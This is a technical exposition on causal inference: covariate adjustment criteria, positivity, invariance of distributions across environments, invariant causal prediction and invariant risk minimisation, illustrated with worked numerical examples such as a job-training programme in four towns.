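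Many statisticians still recommend adjusting for every available covariate measured before treatment. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) calls this the pretreatment criterion and describes the size of the resulting bias as a matter of debate. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculate it for linear models in which every variable has variance one and X has no effect on Y. If all four arrows have the same coefficient r, adjusting for C moves the estimated effect from zero to

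−r⁴ / (1 − r⁴)

For r = 0.3 this is about −0.008. Failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder with the same coefficients would cause a bias of r² = 0.09, about eleven times as large. The M-bias grows quickly as the arrows become stronger. At the largest possible r, about 0.71, its size reaches one third, but U₁ and U₂ then determine C completely, which Ding and Miratrix consider rare in the social sciences.

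Ding and Miratrix also doubt that two hidden traits of the same person would be exactly independent, as the M graph requires. If U₁ and U₂ are correlated, the estimate is biased even without adjustment. When the correlation and the coefficients are all 0.2, adjusting for C reduces the bias by a factor of 1.4. They conclude that adjusting is generally the better choice.

That conclusion depends on the strength of the arrows, which the graph does not show. If C also affects Y directly, leaving C out keeps one back-door path open, and adjusting for C opens another. Cinelli and colleagues point out that without further assumptions we cannot tell which bias is larger. They suggest assuming plausible strengths for the hidden influences and calculating how far the estimate could move. Measuring one of the hidden causes would let us avoid both biases. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024)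 notes that C together with either U₁ or U₂ satisfies the back-door criterion.

Adjusting for a covariate that affects only X can also increase bias if some confounding remains. In a linear model with variables of variance one, suppose a hidden confounder biases the estimate by s, and C affects X with coefficient k and is independent of the confounder. Adjusting for C changes the bias to s / (1 − k²), which is almost three times as large when k = 0.8. Adjustment removes the unconfounded variation in X that came from C, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) therefore objects to the common advice to adjust for strong predictors of treatment.

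### The complete adjustment criterion

The back-door criterion excludes every descendant of X, but adjusting for some of them is harmless. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, consider a drug X, an outcome Y measured soon afterwards, and long-term alcohol abuse C, where it is unknown whether the drinking or the drug came first. If the drinking came first, it may affect both X and Y, and we need to adjust for it. If it came later, it may be an effect of the drug, but it has had no time to influence the outcome. Y is then independent of C given X, so the adjustment formula reduces to p(y|x), which is correct. The investigator can therefore adjust for drinking without knowing the order of events.

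Their adjustment criterion covers such cases. For a single treatment X, it requires that

- C contains no variable on a directed path from X to Y and no descendant of such a variable (X itself does not count), and
- C blocks every path from X to Y that is not directed.

This criterion is complete, meaning that if C fails it, the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer in at least one model on the graph. Shpitser and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model. If C contains a mediator or a descendant of one, they keep only the directed path and the branch to C, as in the coin examples above. If C opens a path that is not directed, they keep only that path and any edges needed for C to open it. X then has no effect on Y, so the correct answer is p(y), but the formula can give a different value.

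The criterion also corresponds to conditional ignorability, an assumption that statisticians often make without drawing a graph. If Yₓ is the outcome a person would have if somebody set X to x, conditional ignorability is the assumption that Yₓ is independent of the treatment the person actually received, given C. Shpitser and colleagues prove that the adjustment formula is correct in every model on a graph exactly when conditional ignorability holds in every model on that graph. Any assumption that justifies the formula for the whole graph therefore implies ignorability, so an investigator who relies on adjustment might as well assume it.

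If a valid adjustment set for a single treatment X contains descendants of X, we can drop them all, and the remaining variables satisfy the more restrictive back-door criterion. With several treatments, a valid set may exist even when no set satisfies the criterion. Maathuis and Colombo give an example with three treatments, one of which lies on a back-door path from another to Y. Setting that treatment already blocks the path, so no covariates are needed, but no set satisfies Pearl's criterion, which must hold for each treatment separately.

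Pearl's front-door criterion gives an alternative to adjustment for obtaining p(y|do(x)) from observational data, and it can apply even if a hidden variable confounds X and Y. It requires that measured mediators M intercept every directed path from X to Y, that no back-door path from X to M is open, and that X blocks every back-door path from M to Y. Under these conditions, p(y|do(x)) = Σₘ p(m|x) Σₓ′ p(y|x′,m) p(x′).

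### Partly known graphs

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows the graph. Data often leave the direction of some arrows open, and hidden common causes may exist anywhere. Maathuis and Colombo therefore ask which sets satisfy their two invariance conditions in every graph that remains possible. The answer resembles Pearl's criterion. C must contain no possible descendant of X, and it must block every back-door path, where a back-door path is now any path that does not start with an arrow out of X known to be free of hidden confounding. (Where the graph leaves it open whether some variable on a path is a collider, the path does not need checking.)

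This generalised back-door criterion is sufficient, but some valid adjustment sets fail it. In the example of the drug that may have led to drinking, setting X changes the distribution of C, so the first invariance condition fails even though the adjustment formula is correct.

Perković and colleagues give a generalised adjustment criterion that identifies every valid adjustment set, both for known graphs and for graphs with uncertain arrows or hidden variables. They keep the two requirements of Shpitser and colleagues, extend them to possible mediators and their possible descendants, and add a third. The third, amenability, requires every path that might be directed from X to Y to start with an arrow that definitely leaves X and is not confounded by a hidden common cause. If we know only that an arrow joins X and Y, for instance, the graph is not amenable. The correct answer would be p(y|x)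 if the arrow points from X to Y and p(y) if it points from Y to X, so no single adjustment is right for both.

Perković and colleagues also give a direct way to construct a valid set. It contains all possible ancestors of X and Y, except X and Y themselves, the possible mediators, and the possible descendants of those mediators. If this set fails the criterion, every other set fails too. Checking the set path by path would be slow, because a graph with ten covariates and an arrow between every pair of variables has almost ten million paths from X to Y. They instead delete the first arrow of each directed path from X to Y and run a single separation test on the remaining graph, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph.

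Shpitser revised the 2010 adjustment criterion in an unpublished addendum. Perković and colleagues also supply the missing proofs for this revision.

### Stratification and inverse weighting

Once we have chosen C, the simplest way to estimate p(y|do(x)) is to apply the formula directly. We divide the data into strata by the value of C, find the distribution of Y among the cases with X = x in each stratum, and average these distributions, weighting each by its stratum's share of all the cases. We obtained 0.60 this way.

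Inverse weighting arrives at the same number without computing anything stratum by stratum. Because p(x,y,c) = p(y|x,c) p(x|c) p(c), we can rewrite the adjustment formula as

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(x,y,c) / p(x|c)

Each case with X = x therefore counts 1/p(x|c) times. In the example, people with high education had an 80% chance of enrolling, so each one who enrolled counts 1.25 times. People with low education had a 20% chance, so each one who enrolled counts 5 times. The 320 and 40 enrolled people with jobs become 400 and 200, which again makes 600 out of 1,000. The weights turn the 400 and 100 people who enrolled into 500 and 500, so the weighted group has the same distribution of education as the population.

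With few strata and plenty of data, stratification and inverse weighting agree exactly. If C has many possible values, most strata contain few cases or none, and we need a statistical model to make up for the missing data. Stratification then becomes a regression that predicts Y from X and C, and inverse weighting needs a model that predicts X from C. Either method can give a wrong estimate if its model is wrong.

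Perković and colleagues work out the case where all the variables are jointly Gaussian, in which the effect of X is its coefficient in a linear regression of Y on X and C. The other coefficients need not equal the effects of their variables. In the job-training example, the coefficient of education is 0.4, but setting education to high instead of low would raise employment by 0.58, because educated people are also more likely to enrol.

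### Positivity

Both methods need people with X = x in every stratum of C. Positivity is the requirement that every value of X has non-zero probability in every stratum. Pearl builds positivity into his definition by calling an effect identifiable if it can be computed from distributions in which every combination of values has positive probability.

Suppose nobody with low education enrols, and the rest of the example is unchanged. P(Y=1|X=1,C=0) is undefined, and the weight 1/p(x|c) would require division by zero. People with high education contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to P(Y=1|do(X=1)). People with low education could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so we can only conclude from the data that P(Y=1|do(X=1)) lies between 0.40 and 0.90. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

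A regression would still return a single number. If we assume that the programme adds the same amount at both levels of education, we can use the people with high education to estimate that amount as 0.3, and then fill in the missing probability as 0.4. This is correct here because we built the example that way. In a real study, we could not test the assumption with the data. A more cautious investigator could estimate the effect only for people with high education, which answers a narrower question.

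Probabilities close to zero can also make the estimate unreliable. If 1% of people with low education enrolled, each person in that 1% would count 100 times, and a few unusual cases could change the estimate considerably.

Adding covariates can make a back-door set easier to find but positivity harder to satisfy. Twenty binary covariates define more than a million strata, and if some combination of them determines X, positivity fails outright. It also fails if X determines C, as when X is an image that shows the confounder, because each image then occurs in only one stratum.

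## Which distributions stay the same across environments?

If a job-training programme opens in a second town, its recruiters may choose people differently and the residents may have more schooling, even though nobody has set any variable to a fixed value. If the equations are autonomous, such a change of environment replaces some of the factors p(vᵢ|paᵢ) in the joint distribution and leaves the rest unchanged. Any probability we can compute from the unchanged factors alone is the same in both environments.

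### Drawing the environment into the graph

To find out which conditional distributions stay the same across environments, we add E to the graph as a node, with an arrow from E to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments. (The switch F we used to derive rules 2 and 3 is a special case, with a single arrow into X.) If S d-separates E from Y, then Y is independent of E given S, so p(y|s,e) = p(y|s) for every environment e.

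The parents of Y always pass this test if E has no arrow into Y, because Y is independent, given its parents, of every variable that it does not influence. Other sets may pass or fail. In the chain X → M → Y, for instance, p(y|x) stays the same if the distribution of X changes, but not if the effect of X on M changes. Conditioning on an effect W of Y is safe if the mechanism that generates W stays the same. If that mechanism changes, W is a collider on the path E → W ← Y, and conditioning on it makes Y depend on the environment.

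For an interventional distribution, we first remove the arrows into X, as the intervention does, and then check whether any open path leads from E to Y. If none does, p(y|do(x)) is the same in every environment.

### The job-training programme in four towns

Suppose four towns run the programme, and in all of them the probability of employment is

P(Y=1|x,c) = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.4c

Town 1 is the town from the earlier example. Town 2 recruits more evenly across the two levels of education, and Town 3 recruits mainly people with low education. Town 4 recruits the same way as Town 1, but 80% of its residents have high education.

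| Town | P(X=1\|C=1) | P(X=1\|C=0) | P(C=1) | P(Y=1\|X=1) | P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The first three towns differ only in the mechanism for enrolment, so E has a single arrow, into X. Conditioning on X opens the path E → X ← C → Y, and the employment rate among people who enrolled falls from 0.72 to 0.48. Somebody who learned the rate in Town 1 and used it in Town 3 would be wrong by 24 percentage points. The gap between people who enrolled and people who did not would also shrink, from 54 points to 6. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) stays at 0.60, because the intervention removes the only arrow that leaves E. (The surgery estimator, a classifier that a later section describes, relies on this kind of stability.)

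In Town 4 the arrow from E goes into C instead. Intervening on X does not block the path E → C → Y, so the adjusted value rises to 0.72. The back-door adjustment formula is still correct, but it averages over p(c), which has changed. The value 0.60 was a correct causal estimate in Town 1, but it would be wrong in Town 4. The programme's effect is still 30 percentage points, but only because we assumed that it adds the same amount at both levels of education.

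Of the quantities we have considered, only p(y|x,c) is the same in all four towns. Even it would change if a recession made jobs scarcer, because that would alter the mechanism that determines Y. Whether a distribution is invariant therefore depends on which mechanisms change, and a causal quantity such as p(y|do(x)) can be less stable than an ordinary conditional probability.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

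With only one feature X and a label Y, the direction of the causal arrow determines which conditional distribution stays the same across environments. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) worked out the consequences for machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. If X causes Y and nothing confounds them, the mechanisms are p(x) and p(y|x). A change in p(x) does not change p(y|x), so a predictor that has learned p(y|x) correctly is still correct. If Y causes X, the mechanisms are p(y) and p(x|y). A change in how common each label is does not change p(x|y), but it does change p(y|x).

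For example, suppose that 90% of people with a disease have a symptom, compared with 10% of everyone else. If half the population has the disease, a person with the symptom has it with probability 0.9. If only a tenth of the population has it, that probability is

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

although the disease produces the symptom exactly as before.

Schölkopf and colleagues also argued that the direction determines whether unlabelled data can help. They took independence of mechanisms to mean that the mechanisms can change separately and also contain no information about one another. We can learn p(x) from unlabelled examples. In the causal direction, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so more unlabelled examples should not improve a predictor, but in the anticausal direction they can. In the example, 18% of the second population has the symptom. This share must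 equal 0.1 + 0.8 × P(Y=1), so we can calculate, without diagnosing anybody, that 10% has the disease. We can then correct the predictor with Bayes' rule.

That argument assumes p(x|y) is the same in both populations. If the symptom had become more common for some other reason, such as a pollen season, the same calculation would give the wrong prevalence. The distinction between p(y|x) and p(x|y) would also fail if X and Y had a hidden common cause, since both would then mix several mechanisms.

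### Invariant causal prediction

So far we have used a known graph to find invariant distributions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) instead uses invariance to look for the causes of Y when the graph is unknown. The distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment, so if the distribution of Y given some set of variables differs between environments, that set cannot be the set of parents. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, uses data from several environments to rule out such sets.

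The main version of the method is linear. It assumes that there is some set S* of predictors for which, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = μ + Σ γₖ Xₖᵉ + εᵉ

where the sum runs over the members of S*. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves may have any distribution. In a linear structural causal model without hidden variables, the parents of Y satisfy this assumption if the environments arise from interventions on any variables except Y. The investigator needs to know which environment each case came from, but not which variables the interventions affected.

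The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, test the hypothesis that Y has the same regression on S, with the same noise, in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis.
3. Report the variables that belong to all the subsets kept.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. For each environment, the first test fits a regression to the data from all the others and checks whether its errors in the environment left out are larger than chance would explain. The second fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments. It is faster but ignores the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

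We can run the procedure on the four towns, assuming samples so large that we know every probability exactly. The two candidate causes, X and C, form four subsets.

| Subset | Probability to compare | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | P(Y=1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| X | P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| C | P(Y=1\|C=1) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
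| X and C | P(Y=1\|X=1,C=1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With all four towns, only the last subset passes, and we correctly report that enrolment and education are both causes of employment. With only Towns 1 and 4, C alone would also pass, and we would report only education. With only Towns 1, 2 and 3, the empty subset would pass and we would report no causes, because half the residents enrol in each town and the overall employment rate happens to be the same.

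### The coverage guarantee

Reporting too little is the price of a strong guarantee. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With probability at least 1 − α, the test does not reject S*. S* is then one of the subsets we intersect, so the intersection lies inside S*. Errors on other subsets cannot change this, because wrongly keeping one can only shrink the intersection, and wrongly rejecting one still leaves S* among the subsets we intersect. We can therefore test thousands of subsets without correcting α for their number.

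The method also gives confidence intervals for the coefficients. We calculate the usual interval from the pooled data for each subset kept, then take the union of these intervals. The union contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The guarantee does not cover how many causes the method will find. With a single environment, or several identical ones, the empty subset passes, so the method identifies no causes. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of causes found but never shrink it. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that this set contains every parent of Y if, for each variable other than Y, some environment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. Fewer interventions are often enough. For example, if every other parent of Y has an arrow into one particular parent, a single environment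 that disturbs that parent is enough to identify them all, unless coefficients happen to cancel.

The environments must not depend on Y. We may split a data set by any variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time, but splitting by Y or one of its effects would invalidate the test. If an environment directly changes the mechanism for Y, no subset is invariant unless the changes happen to cancel, and with enough data the method returns nothing.

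The search can take a lot of computation, because p predictors have 2ᵖ subsets. Thirteen predictors give 8,192, and thirty give more than a billion. The investigator can stop as soon as the empty subset passes, since the answer is then certain to be empty, but a search that finds causes has to cover all the subsets. Investigators usually select a few promising predictors first with an ordinary regression method. If that selection includes all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the coverage of the whole procedure is at least 1 − 2α.

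### Genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. Their method reported a false cause in at most about 5% of cases, as intended, while the error rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more in some systems. But their method was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed for non-Gaussian noise.

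They also applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. To check a claim that one gene affects another, the researchers withheld the strain lacking the first gene from the analysis, then looked at whether the second gene's activity in that strain was extreme compared with normal yeast. Six of the eight gene pairs the method proposed passed this check. Random guesses would pass about 9% of the time, and none of the four rival methods had more than two passes among its eight strongest candidates.

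This is good evidence that the method's few claims are usually right. But if random guesses pass the check 9% of the time, several hundred thousand pairs would pass it, so the method found a tiny share of the effects, even if many of the others are indirect. The accuracy also depended on discarding target genes for which no model fitted well. When this safeguard was more lenient, 9 of 21 pairs passed.

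Another application used data on 4,739 American pupils to study whether they later obtained a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college and those who lived farther away. Of the 8,192 subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the test, and only two predictors had a clear effect in all 1,565: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct effect on obtaining a degree, which is debatable because pupils who live nearby can save money by staying at home. A strong direct effect would probably make every subset fail, but the test could miss a weak one. Unlike the yeast study, this one had no experiment to check the answer against.

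### Nonlinear relations

The linear tests can mislead if the true relations are nonlinear. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example in which X₁ causes Y and both cause X₂. A linear regression of Y on X₁ alone looks different across environments, while one on both X₁ and X₂ looks the same. The linear method therefore reports X₂, an effect of Y, as one of its causes. The functions must be finely tuned for this to happen, but the example shows that the coverage guarantee does not hold without the assumption of linearity.

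Their extension tests directly whether Y is independent of E given X_S, the variables in S. The search, the intersection and the proof of coverage stay the same. But no useful test of conditional independence controls its error rate for every possible distribution, so each one has to assume that the dependence is simple in some respect. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests in simulations. One fairly robust test fits a single nonlinear model to all the data and compares the distribution of its errors across environments. None of the tests found causes easily when Y had more than two parents.

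Their example also shows a weakness of the intersection. They looked for causes of national fertility rates, with continents as environments, and three subsets passed. One contained only mortality among children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality together with various economic and social measures. The two mortality rates are so strongly correlated that either can replace the other, so no variable appears in all three subsets and the intersection is empty.

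But every subset that passed contains one of the two mortality rates. If the set of Y's parents is one of those subsets, which is true with probability at least 1 − α, then at least one of the two rates is a cause of fertility. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a pair a defining set, a smallest possible set that shares a member with every subset that passed. An investigator can then report that child mortality matters without saying which measure of it does. Like the original method, this relies on having measured all the important common causes, and the researchers call their choice of variables debatable.

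### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search over subsets by fitting a single regression with all the predictors. Each predictor has its own coefficient in each environment, and the model treats these coefficients as draws from a common distribution whose mean and spread it also estimates. A predictor counts as invariant if its coefficients are clearly different from zero and nearly equal across environments. A pooling factor measures how nearly equal they are. As the data accumulate, it approaches 1 if the true coefficients are identical and 0 if they are not.

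In simulations with 3 to 20 variables, the original method's running time grew exponentially, while the Bayesian method's grew much more slowly. The Bayesian method was also less conservative. In a simulated study of how long buses wait at stops, the true causes were the numbers of passengers getting on and getting off. With 500 observations per stop, the Bayesian method found both causes, while the original found only the number getting on. On the college data, both methods selected test scores and fathers' education, and the Bayesian method also selected low family income.

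However, testing coefficients in one large regression differs from testing subsets. Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes W. If the mechanism for W never changes, W has a stable, non-zero coefficient and passes both checks, although it is an effect of Y. The original method would drop W if X alone also gave an invariant regression. If the mechanism for W does change, the coefficient of X in the joint regression usually changes too, and the new method may miss a true cause. Its theorem guarantees that we learn which coefficients are stable, but we need further assumptions to conclude that the stable ones belong to causes. Madaleno and colleagues themselves mention the amount of computation the sampling algorithm requires and the need to choose suitable prior distributions.

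### Invariant subsets for prediction

Taking the intersection makes sense for avoiding false causal claims, but it can discard information that is useful for prediction in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, therefore look for subsets that pass a test of invariance in the training environments, and use the one that predicts best.

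In the earlier example, exposure to a toxin (X₁) causes a disease (Y), which causes a symptom (X₂). If the training environments differ only in how many people are exposed, then X₁ alone passes the test, and so do X₁ and X₂ together. Exposure predicts the disease correctly 80% of the time, and adding the symptom raises this to 90%. The intersection of these two sets contains only X₁, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would use both features.

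This works only if the chosen subset is also invariant in the new environment. Suppose everybody there takes a medicine that suppresses the symptom, and half of them have the disease. The predictor that uses both features will classify everyone as healthy and be right half the time, while a predictor that uses exposure alone would still be right 80% of the time. Data from the training environments can't reveal this problem, because the mechanism for the symptom was the same in all of them.

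Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove that predicting from an invariant subset S is the best policy in the worst case, if the only thing we know about the new environment is that p(y|s) is unchanged. To see why, take any predictor that uses other features as well. For every possible environment there is another with the same distribution of S and Y, but in which the other features are pure noise. In that second environment the predictor cannot have a smaller average squared error than one based on S alone, whose error is the same in both. Its worst-case error is therefore at least as large. In a milder environment the extra features may still help, so the theorem favours S only for someone who needs protection against any such change. (Invariant risk minimisation extends the search from subsets of measured variables to features that a network learns.)

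### Unobserved causes

All these methods are on firmest ground if the investigator has measured every cause of Y that matters. Peters and colleagues show that a violation often leads to silence rather than error. If a hidden variable carries the influence of the environment to Y, it may be that no subset of the measured variables is invariant, and the method reports nothing. If some subset does pass, the variables in the intersection are still ancestors of Y, though perhaps not parents. (This result assumes faithfulness and unlimited data.)

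Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, work out what happens for different positions of the hidden variable. The easier case is a hidden mediator, X → H → Y. Suppose that the training programme affects employment only through skills that nobody measures. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|h) p(h|x)

where the sum runs over the values of H. Both factors on the right are mechanisms, so p(y|x) is invariant as long as neither changes. In the graph of the measured variables, X takes the place of H as a parent of Y. More generally, if hidden variables act only as mediators or as independent sources of noise in Y, the distribution of Y is invariant given its measured parents and the measured parents of its hidden parents. The condition is that no environment changes the mechanisms of the hidden variables. If one town had better instructors,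 the same enrolment would produce different skills, and p(y|x) would change.

With a hidden confounder, even that condition is not enough. Borriero and colleagues consider a linear model in which H affects both X and Y, and a measured variable Z affects only X. In a simple version,

X = Z + H + U, Y = X + H + V

where Z, H, U and V are independent and H has variance one. If we regress Y on X and Z, the coefficient of X is

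1 + 1 / (1 + var(U))

If U has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in another, the coefficient is 1.5 in the first and 1.25 in the second. Y and H are generated the same way in both environments, but a noisier X is weaker evidence about H. In the graph, conditioning on X opens the path E → X ← H → Y, and no measured variable can block it.

The equation for Y and the distribution of H + V are still the same in both environments. Borriero and colleagues call this weak invariance, and drop the requirement that the error be independent of X. The distribution p(y|do(x)), in which Y rises by exactly 1 for each unit of X, also stays the same. The distribution of Y given X changes between the environments, although they describe weak invariance as a property of that distribution.

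To use weak invariance, we must look for coefficients that give Y minus its predicted value the same distribution in every environment. Peters and colleagues' original paper suggested this version of the test and proved that its coverage guarantee still holds if the environment is independent of the hidden variables and affects Y only through the predictors. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, and trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical as the number of predictors grows.

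Borriero and colleagues instead use instrumental variables, such as Z in the example, which affect a confounded predictor and have no other connection with Y. They simulated a system with two outcomes, eight predictors and five hidden variables, two of which were confounders. In 50 simulated data sets, their procedure found the correct set of parents 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the version that ignores confounding. However, they specified in advance which effects might be confounded and supplied a valid instrument for each. Investigators can seldom do this with such confidence. They also chose the best-fitting subset that passed, rather than the intersection of all passing subsets, so the original proof of coverage does not apply.

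Their test on real data used measurements of proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, with two of the molecules as outcomes. When they analysed all the variables, the procedure selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as parents. They then treated Jnk as unmeasured. PKC and Akt alone failed the ordinary test of invariance but passed the version that allows for a hidden confounder (p = 0.55). One would expect this pattern if Jnk confounds the effect of PKC, though the high p-value shows only that the data did not contradict invariance.

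## How does invariant risk minimisation use this?

Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that are already measured and named. For an image classifier the measured variables are pixels, and no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label, because the same object appears in different places in different images. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) raises this objection and asks what a causal graph between pixels would be. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead look for invariance in features that a model computes from the pixels. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains the model so that a single classifier on top of those features is optimal in every training environment.

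The motivating example for invariant risk minimisation is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The relation between grass and cows differs between the countries, while the relation between the animal's shape and the label does not. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), shuffles all the photographs together and so loses this information.

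### The objective

Write Φ for the representation, a function that turns an input into features, and w for the classifier that turns the features into a prediction. The risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the average error of the two combined in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, in every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower risk on Φ than w.

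Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint excludes any representation for which different environments need different classifiers. To check the constraint for a single Φ, we have to find the best classifier in every environment, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another (a bilevel problem).

The constraint has a simple statistical meaning. If the features have the value h and we predict the number a, the expected squared error is

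Var(Y|h) + (E[Y|h] − a)²

which is smallest when a is the average of Y among the cases with features h. One classifier can therefore be optimal in several environments only if E[Y|Φ(X)=h] is the same in all of them, for every h that occurs in more than one. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, with probabilities in place of averages. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, who was one of the four authors of the original paper, writes the constraint for classification as the independence of Y and E given Φ(X). This is the independence that we tested with d-separation in the four towns, but with learned features in place of measured variables.

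For a numerical outcome, the constraint applies only to the mean of Y, so the noise may be larger in one environment than in another. Invariant causal prediction does not allow this difference in noise.

The objective also minimises the error because invariance alone does not make a representation useful. If Y has the same mean in every environment, for example, a representation that ignores the input satisfies the constraint.

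### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with an outcome that has one cause and one effect among the features:

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N₂, X₂ = Y + N₃

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. N₁ and N₂ both have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and N₃ always has variance 1.

Both features are noisy measurements of Y. X₁ misses it by an error of variance σ² and X₂ by an error of variance 1. The best prediction from both weights each feature by the inverse of its error variance:

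E[Y|x₁,x₂] = x₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ²x₂ / (σ² + 1)

The weights depend on σ², and so does the coefficient when we regress Y on X₂ alone.

| Features used | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ is the same in both environments, so IRM should select it. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives coefficients of about 0.06 and 0.94. Training error favours ERM, whose mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on X₁.

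Suppose somebody sets X₂ to 100 in a new environment. The ERM predictor returns values near 94 although Y still averages zero, so the predictor's mean squared error rises to about 8,800. The regression on X₁ is as accurate as before. The error of any linear predictor that uses X₂ grows without bound as X₂ is set to larger values, so its worst-case error is infinite.

Several older methods also fail here. Minimising the larger of the two training errors amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, so it too relies on X₂. Some methods for adapting to new conditions look for features that have the same distribution in every environment, but the distribution of X₁ changes. With enough data, invariant causal prediction rejects every subset, including X₁ alone, because the variance of Y's noise differs between environments, so it reports no causes.

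### The example in terms of do

The example has the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, like the toxin, the disease and the symptom. So p(y|do(x₁)) = p(y|x₁), which has mean x₁, and p(y|do(x₂)) = p(y), which has mean zero. Intervening on both features gives p(y|do(x₁, x₂)) = p(y|x₁).

The invariant predictor, which returns x₁, is therefore the mean of Y under an intervention that sets the features. ERM instead estimates the observational mean of Y given both features, which puts most of the weight on X₂ because X₂ is good evidence about Y as long as nobody intervenes on it. Only the interventional mean is invariant, since the variance of Y after do(x₁) is σ², which differs between environments.

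For the general case, Arjovsky and colleagues define the environments in which a predictor ought to work. They start from a structural causal model and let an intervention replace any of its equations, with a constant or with another equation. An intervention is valid if

- the graph still has no cycles,
- E[Y|Pa(Y)], the mean of Y given its parents, does not change, and
- the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

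Valid interventions can change the features in any way, but they must not change how the outcome responds on average to its causes. In the job-training example, a new way of recruiting people would be valid, while a recession that made jobs scarcer would not. Arjovsky and colleagues then assert without proof that three properties of a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant across all valid environments, it has the lowest possible worst-case error across them, and it predicts the mean of Y from Y's parents alone.

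As we saw earlier, if we intervene to set all of Y's parents, the distribution of Y is p(y|pa(y)). The predictor that "Invariant Risk Minimization" describes is therefore the mean of p(y|do(pa(y))), as in the example with X₁.

### What the method takes from Pearl

The 2019 paper uses definitions from causal inference, but none of its calculations. It takes the structural model, and the idea of an environment as an intervention on that model, from Pearl and others. It cites the do-calculus and Donald Rubin's ignorability assumption as ways to determine which conditional distributions stay the same after an intervention. These ideas explain why an invariant predictor might be causal.

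IRM applies none of the three rules of the do-calculus and does not average over p(c) as back-door adjustment does. Its user chooses no covariates and needs no causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because some laws hold under all conditions but are hard to draw as a graph. In the ideal gas law, for instance, it is unclear which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which. A note on Bottou's website, *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, gives the same reason for moving away from graphs.

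In the job-training example, if IRM is given both enrolment and education as features, it should learn p(y|x,c), which was the same in all four towns. That is also the interventional distribution when somebody sets both variables. But suppose the data come from Towns 1 and 2 and record only enrolment. The employment rate among people who enrolled is 0.72 in one town and 0.64 in the other, so a representation that keeps enrolment violates the constraint. IRM has to discard enrolment and predict the overall rate of 0.45 for everybody.

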